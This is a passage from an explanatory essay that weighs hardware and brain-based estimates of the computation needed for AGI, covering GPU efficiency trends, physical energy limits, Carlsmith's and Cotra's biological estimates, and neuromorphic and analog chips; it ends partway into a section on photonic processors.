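Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at the company Together AI, answered within a week. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes his argument. Fu accepts that physical limits exist but thinks developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Large training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do. When models answer users, they often use less than 10%. Fu expects further gains from training with 4-bit numbers. He also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs could produce.

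If a training run uses 20% of its chips' capacity, perfect use would make it five times as fast. Real programs never reach 100%, because GPUs have to wait for data and for one another. Reaching 50% would make the run 2.5 times as fast. Developers can make this gain only once, because utilization can't exceed 100%. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research institute Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Going from 20% to perfect utilization would therefore supply one more year of growth at that rate.

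The potential gain looks larger for answering users, where 5% utilization leaves room for at most a 20-fold improvement. But much of the idle time comes from the memory bottleneck, because a chip that answers one user does only a few calculations with each weight it fetches. Serving many users together lets the chip use each fetched weight several times, though each user then waits longer. So Fu's low utilization figures partly reflect the problem of moving data that Dettmers describes.

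Fu and Dettmers disagree about how much of the problem software can solve. Fu worked on FlashAttention, a program that computes attention while accessing memory less often. Recent results suggest that such improvements are still possible. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's software changes raised performance by as much as 1.6 times between versions 6.0 and 6.1 of the inference test in MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks on which companies run the same AI models on different machines. AI may also speed up this work. In a January 2026 debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a chip uses its circuits.

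Fu points out that models lag behind chips. If chips had stopped improving in 2025, AI would still have benefited for a year or two from chips that developers had ordered but not yet used. After that, only new chips could continue the trend.

### What a dollar and a watt have bought

Data on chip sales contradict the claim that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Epoch AI combined the prices and specifications of 24 AI chips and weighted them by sales. From 2023 to 2025, the performance an average dollar bought rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. To measure performance, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by how many bits long its numbers are. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits shows no gain, so the moves to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers can't explain the increase.

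Over a longer period, NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dettmers, because the P100 had no tensor cores, and he counts those among the one-time gains. The A100 of 2020 is a fairer baseline because it had both tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 offers about 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, or nearly 30% growth a year over five years. That is slower, but it came after the supposed peak and without help from shorter number formats.

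Progress was also uneven. Performance per dollar hardly rose from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Someone looking only at the flat period could easily have concluded that improvement had ended.

Dettmers reasonably objects that these figures describe peak speed, which is worthless if memory can't keep up. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) provides a better test because it measures a large language model at work. Each GB200 processed users' text 3.8 times as fast as an H100, from the previous generation, and generated new text 4.8 times as fast. Those results relied partly on 4-bit numbers. With the older formats, the GB200 was still about 2.7 times as fast at processing text and 3.3 times as fast at generating it. It also costs more and uses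 more power, so the gains per dollar and per watt are smaller.

Much of the improvement came from memory and from connections between chips, where Dettmers locates the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* compares systems from the same generation, where linking 72 GPUs rather than 8 with fast connections raised the output of each GPU by as much as 4.4 times. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a chip with 50% more memory produced up to 2.83 times as much text, because the extra memory allowed the work to be divided more efficiently. Dettmers is right that data movement is the main constraint, but engineers were still relaxing it years after 2018.

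Energy efficiency has followed a similar course. Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the number of calculations leading chips could do per joule had doubled about every two years. Demand for computation is growing faster, which is why new data centers need so much more electricity than old ones.

### How the forecast did in 2026

Vera Rubin was the first new generation of NVIDIA chips after Dettmers's essay. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published its results on MLPerf's training benchmarks, which measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality. Each Rubin GPU did 1.4 to 2 times as much work as a GB300 in the same time, depending on the model. In the best case, 1,024 Rubin GPUs finished in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes.

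NVIDIA's figures for answering users are much higher. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a provisional result of more than 10 times the output per watt on Kimi K3, a large model. An earlier company post, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), put the gain at up to 30 times. But HardverFokusz.hu reports that Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 on a more conventional MLPerf inference test.

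The tenfold figure depends heavily on the speed chosen for the comparison. When each user had to receive at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, 48 GB300s could handle only 48 requests at a time, while 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024. The older system would probably compare better if users accepted slower answers. The Rubin system drew about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, compared with 1.25 for the GB300 system. The gap in power use may be smaller in training, because the GB300s were lightly loaded in this comparison, but some of the 1.4-fold to twofold gain in training probably comes from using more electricity.

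Even the lowest of these figures is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's statement that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". His forecast about scaling is harder to judge, because two years from his essay is December 2027. Scaling showed no clear sign of halting by November 2026. Epoch AI still estimated that training computation was growing fivefold a year, although a trend fitted to data since 2020 could hide a recent slowdown. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest known data center had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expected one of Meta's to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

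The same data suggest that scaling depends less on better chips than Dettmers supposes. If training computation grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, the remaining factor of about 3.4 has to come from spending. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. So if chips stopped improving, the same growth in spending would still more than triple the available computation each year. But spending can't grow that fast for long. At 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Dettmers is therefore right that exponential costs will eventually end this growth, but the limit would be financial, set by the size of the economy rather than the physics of chips.

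### How far transistors can go

The ultimate limit on energy comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. A bit can be 0 or 1. To erase it is to put it into a fixed state whatever it was before, so that two possible states become one. The laws of thermodynamics don't allow this reduction in the number of possible states to happen for free. The surroundings have to absorb at least a certain amount of heat, which is

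E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, or about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. The figures from Ho and colleagues in the table below show how far above this minimum the chips of the early 2020s were.

| Operation | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit (Landauer's minimum) | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
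| Switching one transistor (estimated minimum for present technology) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Reading one bit from separate memory | about 5 × 10⁻¹² |

Present technology can't get close to Landauer's minimum. Nearly all chips use CMOS, a way of building circuits from silicon transistors that represent 0 and 1 by electric charge. A transistor that switched with only the minimum energy would make constant errors, because heat would randomly flip it. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times the minimum.

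Wires are an even bigger problem. Each time a signal changes, the chip has to charge or discharge a wire, and the energy this takes for each arithmetic operation is roughly

E = C × L × N × V²,

where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) per meter, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors shorten the wires, but the capacitance per meter has hardly changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage helps a great deal, since half the voltage means a quarter of the energy. Chips already run at about 0.7 volts, however, and much below 0.2 volts transistors leak too much current or become unreliable.

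Ho and colleagues chose a plausible range for each quantity, repeatedly drew random values from those ranges, and calculated the best possible efficiency for each draw. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100 at the same numerical precision. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40 or 1,000. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the 200-fold limit around 2038. If the limit were 40 or 1,000, they would reach it around 2033 or 2043, respectively.

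This limit would eventually affect cost as well. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore lower the price of computation a great deal before electricity became the main expense. After that, computation could get much cheaper only if chips used less energy or electricity cost less.

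The CMOS limit is also far above Landauer's. At the central estimate, a 4-bit operation on the best possible CMOS chip would take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. If the operation erased 300 bits, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range for the number of transistors switched, Landauer's minimum would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The best CMOS chip would thus still use roughly 250 times the minimum energy, and the H100 uses about 50,000 times the minimum.

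### Which chips each limit applies to

Some of the obstacles apply only to GPUs or to the way companies sell and use them. The price of a GPU includes NVIDIA's profit. In Epoch AI's figures, one of Google's own chips offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, partly because Google pays little more than the cost of production. GPUs also carry circuits that let them run many kinds of program. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as the arithmetic needs. A more specialized chip could leave out some of the extra transistors, but it might become useless if researchers changed their algorithms.

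Every chip that keeps memory separate from arithmetic, including Google's, uses energy to fetch data. Putting the two in the same place, as some unconventional chips do, would reduce that energy. The limits on wires and voltage apply to any CMOS chip that represents bits by electric charge, whatever its layout. Chips that compute with light or with continuous quantities would avoid some of these limits, and Ho and colleagues exclude both kinds from their estimate.

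Landauer's minimum applies to any machine that erases information, whatever it is made of. In principle, a computer could avoid it by using reversible operations, which erase nothing because they keep enough information to run backward. Such computers are very difficult to build from ordinary transistors. No design can avoid the limit set by the speed of light. Light travels only 16 centimeters in one tick of an H100's clock, so a machine the size of a building can't behave like a single fast processor.

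Dettmers's conclusion about AGI also depends on a premise about how much computation AGI requires. If AGI required a few hundred times as much as today's best systems use, better CMOS chips and better utilization could probably supply it without more electricity. If it required a billion times as much, even a computer operating at Landauer's minimum would fall far short on the same amount of power.

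## Estimates from the human brain

The human brain is the one system that everyone agrees has general intelligence, so researchers have tried to estimate how much computation AGI needs from how much the brain does. The brain doesn't work in FLOP, so they have to convert its activity into an equivalent number of FLOP. It contains about 86 billion neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. The spikes pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses, whose strengths can change with learning.

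### Counting synapses and spikes

The most thorough estimate is in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report. His main method is to count the signals, or spikes, that arrive at synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but by one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second.

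A program then has to imitate what each arriving spike does. In the simplest model, the spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. This takes one addition, or one FLOP, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough. Real neurons are more complicated and also learn, so allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

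Another method starts from a part of the nervous system that engineers can already imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. This method avoids having to decide which details of a neuron matter. But Carlsmith gives it less weight, because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what most brain regions compute.

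The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the FLOP per second needed to match it. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules (Landauer's limit), so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the required FLOP per second probably don't exceed limits of this kind, though he doesn't consider the argument airtight. A process that erases few bits could still take many FLOP to imitate.

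Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Both figures assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. They also don't establish the minimum. He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to build a bridge but not the smallest number that would work.

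### Why another estimate is a million times higher

In a blog post, Dettmers (2015), whose later essay on chips the previous section discussed, put the brain at about 10²¹ FLOP per second and called this a lower bound. His calculation was

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹.

The first number is the number of neurons, and 200 is how many times a second the program updates each one. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 250 branches of dendrite, the tree-like structure on which most synapses sit. The two fives are included because each update uses the last five moments for each synapse and each branch.

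This implies 8.6 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is within Carlsmith's range, so the estimates differ in how much computation they assign to each synapse. Dettmers's program updates every synapse 200 times a second and uses 6,250 FLOP for each update. Carlsmith counts at most one spike a second per synapse and at most 100 FLOP per spike.

In *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* (2021), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objects that the calculation pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, although a synapse sits on only one of them. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes roughly 10,000 + 250 calculations instead of 10,000 × 250. It could also keep a running record of the neuron's state instead of comparing five past moments with five others, and it could skip inactive synapses, which are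 most of them at any moment. Together these changes cut the total by a factor of about 50,000, to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶. Byrnes warns against treating the result as his own estimate, but it falls within Carlsmith's range.

He seems to be right about the arithmetic. But Dettmers also argues that his formula leaves out a great deal, including chemical signaling inside neurons and changes in which genes are active. There is some evidence that single neurons are complicated. ITPro's *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* describes an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in which researchers needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to reproduce the behavior of one simulated neuron.

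But a complicated neuron may perform a simple computation. Byrnes points out that one can multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which takes vastly more computation than multiplying them directly. Dettmers thinks such savings are unlikely for the brain. He argues that the brain uses so much energy that evolution must have optimized it heavily, and he calls it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms. Chess is a counterexample, at least for one narrow task. Programs with fewer than 50 million weights play better than any person, while a honeybee's brain has about a billion synapses. Nobody knows whether science or engineering would need as little computation.

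### How chips compare with the brain

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. NVIDIA's specifications for the GB300 list a maximum power of 1,400 watts and a speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, which comes to 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By this estimate, the chip uses about 14 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Other estimates of the brain's speed give very different ratios.

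| FLOP per second needed to match the brain | Brain's energy per FLOP, in joules | GB300's energy per FLOP, relative to the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | one-seventh |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 14 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1,400 times |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 14 million times |

At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chip is already more efficient than the brain. At his central figure, the brain is more efficient, but by much less than the 200-fold improvement over the H100 that Ho and colleagues think CMOS chips can reach. At Dettmers's figure, no CMOS chip could ever match the brain's efficiency. The table somewhat overstates the chip's efficiency because it uses peak speed. At 20% utilization, each useful operation would use up to five times as much energy.

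An inefficient machine can still be affordable. Supplying 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes a fifth of a GB300 and 280 watts, or a few cents' worth of electricity an hour. Supplying 10²¹ takes 200,000 GB300s and 280 megawatts. In 2015 Dettmers thought his estimate made a technological singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, unlikely this century. But the largest data center known in late 2026, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, has a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹ 16-bit FLOP per second, slightly more than his estimate. In practice the machines would lose much of that speed waiting for data, as Dettmers has long argued, and an AGI that occupied the world's largest data center would be of limited use. Still, supplying the higher estimate would now be enormously expensive but not impossible.

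### Biological anchors

These figures are for running an AI. Training one takes far more computation, because the model has to process a huge number of examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the training computation from biology and derive a date from it. According to Epoch AI's summary, she asked how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then asked when a developer could afford that much.

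Cotra made six comparisons, or "anchors", and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Three assume a network that runs about as fast as the brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs before it is possible to tell whether a change improved it.

| Anchor | Median training computation, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during one human life, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-speed network, up to about 17 minutes of experience | 10³² | 15% |
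| Brain-speed network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-speed network, 17 minutes to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-speed network, 12 days to 32 years of experience | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was much too low. She adjusted some anchors heavily. For example, a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years (about a billion seconds), but she set the lifetime anchor far higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She was right not to use the unadjusted figure, since Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was nowhere near AGI.

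Cotra then projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and spending would grow. From these projections, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In 1988, Moravec had used a similar method to predict human-level AI around 2010, because he expected supercomputers to match the brain by then. Yudkowsky gives Moravec's figure for the brain as 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of the one Carlsmith cites. Supercomputers passed both speeds before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

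Yudkowsky thinks the date of AGI's arrival depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. Yudkowsky also points out that the brain uses 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power. AI uses energy very differently from a brain, and he expects it to use computation just as differently.

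Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms of Cotra's work. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set limits on when AGI will arrive, which is a more modest claim and easier to accept. But the limits depend on assumptions about growth that turned out to be wrong.

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how these forecasts fared. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, gave 2043. Both researchers had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed. In 2025, John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model and got 2030.

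The growth rate of effective compute matters more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. Effective compute would take 18 years to grow ten-billion-fold at 3.6-fold a year, but less than 10 years at 10.7-fold a year. At the faster rate, growth would close even the millionfold gap between Carlsmith's central figure and Dettmers's in about six years, if it lasts that long.

Alexander thinks that Cotra was right to expect smooth, measurable progress and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky anticipated has not appeared. But he credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting AGI sooner than 2050. The 2030 date isn't independent support for the anchors, since Crox changed the growth rates but kept the biological assumptions. Nobody can check those assumptions until someone builds an AGI, and even then they can be checked only for the method that produced it.

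### If someone finds the brain's algorithm

Whereas Cotra assumed the methods of 2020, Byrnes considers how much hardware AGI would need if researchers discovered a learning algorithm like the brain's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card from 2022, could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This estimate assumes that people have had a few years to make the algorithm efficient.

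Byrnes starts from the low end of Carlsmith's figures and gets at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, while the card can do about 8 × 10¹³. He considers 10¹⁴ generous, because running an algorithm directly should take far less computation than simulating the neurons that carry it out. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console. One programmer's attempt to emulate it perfectly took a PC with a clock about 1,000 times as fast as the console's, while ordinary PCs in the 1990s could play the same games with rougher emulators. Byrnes guesses that running the brain's algorithms directly could take 100 times less computation than simulating its neurons, but says he is offering no justification for this number. Yudkowsky makes a related argument that because neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can do billions of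 steps one after another and may need fewer in total.

Byrnes's argument is weaker on memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through 100 times a second. A reader then reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized 9,000 books. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but kept his 75% estimate. Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, thinks memory would raise the requirement for training to about 1,000 GPUs. Large AI companies have far more than that, so Byrnes's broader point would still hold.

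Training might also take little computation. Twenty years of learning at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took in 2020. A thousand such cards could do it in about a week, if the work could be divided among them and the system could get its experience that quickly.

If all this is right, people already have the necessary hardware at home, and only an idea is missing. Byrnes thinks a small team, perhaps at a startup or a university, could work out the details by trial and error. The discovery could then lead to a very capable system without a long period of building data centers. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the extreme version, which Yudkowsky made well known, in which a small group's program improves itself on very little hardware and goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months.

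Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do, which is the best evidence that a much better learning algorithm exists. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

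Children also learn from what they see and do. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so vision can't account for the whole difference. Evolution provides a head start, though probably not in the form of stored knowledge. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large model, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. That leaves room for a good learning algorithm but not for trillions of words' worth of experience. The comparison still somewhat understates how much the models learn, since they pick up dozens of languages and much law, medicine and programming that no child knows.

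A more efficient algorithm almost certainly exists, but that doesn't show how hard it is to find. Neuroscientists have studied learning in the brain for decades without working out how it happens. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in technologies with so much money at stake, though he names a few, such as wheels on suitcases. The first version of a new algorithm may also be so inefficient that it runs only on the largest clusters, in which case outsiders would probably notice it before anyone got it to work on a gaming PC. Byrnes replies that researchers do most of their experiments on small machines, so the discovery could easily happen on one. His estimates make a sudden arrival possible but don't indicate when it would happen.

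### Copying the brain directly

Brain emulation, which means mapping a brain and running the map as a program, could in principle let engineers skip the search for an algorithm. The first step is a connectome, a complete diagram of the connections between neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of the neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

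An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had a diagram for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The diagram shows where the connections are, but it leaves out much of the information about how strong they are, how they change with experience, and which chemical signals pass between cells by other routes.

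More data might not produce understanding either. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulation of a simple computer chip. They could observe and alter every part of it, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processed information.

Emulating a human brain would probably take more computing power than running an AGI built some other way, because an emulation copies details that may not matter. Most participants at a workshop on brain emulation thought it would need a level of detail that takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP per second. About 200 GB300s could supply the lower figure, and the higher figure is several thousand times the peak speed of the largest data center.

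To make emulation practical, researchers would have to measure the strength of synapses across a whole brain and record how they change as the animal learns. Those recordings might be useful long before anyone could emulate a human brain. If they revealed the rule by which synapses change, engineers could try that rule in an artificial network without having to copy the brain.

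## Laboratory results on new kinds of hardware

Neuromorphic chips borrow ideas from the brain without copying it, while other experimental machines compute with electric currents, light, random noise or quantum states. Most of these designs, other than quantum computers, are meant to use less energy than GPUs do for arithmetic and moving data.

### Neuromorphic chips

A neuromorphic chip consists of many small cores, each of which stores its neurons' weights beside the circuits that use them. This saves energy by moving less data, in addition to the energy saved when neurons are inactive. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe machines with more than a billion artificial neurons. Intel's Hala Point has 1.15 billion, spread over 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has over two billion and draws about 2,000 watts, less than two GB300s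 draw at full power.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such a chip on language, using an adapted model with 370 million weights. Most of the weights are −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scaling factor, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. In place of attention, the model keeps a running summary of the text, so each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text gets.

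Spread over 24 Loihi 2 chips, the model generated 41.5 tokens a second and used 405 millijoules per token. Abreu and colleagues compared it with Qwen2, a transformer with 500 million weights, running on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. At best, Qwen2 generated 15.4 tokens a second and used 785 millijoules per token. The model on Loihi 2 was about 2.7 times as fast and used about half the energy per token.

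However, Qwen2 was much more accurate. It answered 51% of the questions correctly on six standard tests, compared with about 40% for the Loihi model and about 33% for guessing. The Loihi measurements also left out the model's first and last layers, which convert words into numbers and back. The last layer alone would need seven more chips. GPUs also use much less energy per token when they can process a lot of text at once. When reading 16,000 tokens, an H100 running the same model used 0.9 millijoules per token, while Loihi 2 used 3.7.

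Abreu and colleagues had first measured a single chip, which held one of the model's 24 blocks, and estimated from it that the full model would use 59 millijoules per generated token. The full system used nearly seven times as much, partly because the chips had to communicate. The team expects to close most of this gap, but the gap is a good reason to be careful with the results below that rest on simulation or extrapolation.

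Other papers report larger gains. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a tenfold energy saving over small GPUs for a similar system on Loihi 2. In *SymbolicLight V2* (2026), a brain-inspired language model used 7.4 times less energy per token on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, than on a high-end RTX 5090 graphics card. But the GPU calculated with 32-bit numbers, which take more energy than the integers used on the FPGA, and the two devices' power sensors had not been calibrated against each other. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates energy use by counting operations and memory transfers rather than measuring it on a chip.

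Spiking models need suitable chips to show any advantage. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports that on an ordinary GPU, a spiking model with 194 million weights generated text four times more slowly than a GPT-2 model of about the same size. By a rough estimate, it also used three times as much energy per token.

According to Patel and Singh, no neuromorphic chip can yet run a model as large as those leading companies use. The largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those now in wide use.

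### Analog computing inside memory

An analog chip represents a number as a physical quantity, such as a voltage, rather than as 0s and 1s, and lets the laws of physics do the arithmetic. The current through a memory cell equals the voltage across it times the cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows. If each cell's conductance stands for a weight, then the current does the multiplication. Where several cells share a wire, their currents add up, so the total current in wire j is

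I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

where each G is a conductance and each V an input voltage. For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 volts to cells with conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens give 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 microamperes. A grid of such cells does thousands of multiplications at once, and the weights never leave memory. *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems* describes a commercial example, a chip from the company Mythic that holds up to 80 million weights and uses 3 to 4 watts.

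The method suits fixed weights, which engineers write into the cells only once. As *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* explains, attention is harder to run this way. For every token it processes, a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares a new list, the query, with all the stored keys and uses the results to weight and add up the values. The hardware therefore has to write new data constantly, but many analog memory cells are slow to write and wear out.

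*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) presents a circuit design for computing attention. The circuit stores keys and values as electric charge in gain cells, which are quick to write and can be read without erasing their contents. The researchers estimate that it computes attention 100 times as fast as an H100 and uses 70,000 times less energy.

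These figures come from circuit simulations and cover only attention. In simulated tests, a version of GPT-2 (2019) with 124 million weights scored an average of 41.8% using the circuit, while the original scored 43.0%. A larger version, with 1.5 billion weights, lost a little more accuracy.

In the preprint *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024), Leroux, Manea and colleagues explain how they measured two other GPUs. They subtracted the power each GPU drew while idle, which makes the comparison more favorable to the GPUs. But they gave each GPU only twelve attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) to run, far too little work to keep a large GPU busy.

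Leaking charge is also a problem for the design, because the values stored in ordinary silicon cells fade substantially within about 5 milliseconds. The simulation assumes that a token passes through all 12 layers in less than a microsecond, which allows time only for attention. Leroux and colleagues answer that cells made from other materials can hold their charge a thousand times longer.

Analog chips also have to exchange data with digital ones. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), Paul Manea, one of the circuit's designers, warns that converting all the intermediate results of attention to digital form could cancel the savings in energy and chip area. His team avoids most conversions by passing results between analog stages as pulses of varying length. Even so, digital control circuits use about two-thirds of the energy in their design.

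Another 2025 project built a working analog attention module. According to *perovskite neuromorphic engine for transformer architectures*, networks based on it tracked objects in video and answered questions about images with accuracy similar to that of a workstation with a GPU, while using 1.7% as much energy.

Engineers can also put ordinary digital arithmetic circuits inside memory chips or next to them. The gains are much smaller but apply to much larger models. Patel and Singh describe a research design called AttAcc, which computes attention in memory and leaves everything else to GPUs. For a model with 175 billion weights, AttAcc improved speed by up to 2.8 times and energy efficiency by up to 2.7 times over a conventional system with the same memory capacity. Patel and Singh consider this approach one of the most promising near-term solutions to the memory bottleneck.

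### Photonic processors

Light can be used to multiply numbers too. If a beam's brightness represents one number and a filter lets through a fraction that represents another, the brightness on the far side represents their product. A detector that collects several beams adds the products. Sending signals as light doesn't require charging wires, which takes much of the energy in digital chips, and beams of different colors can share a path without interfering.

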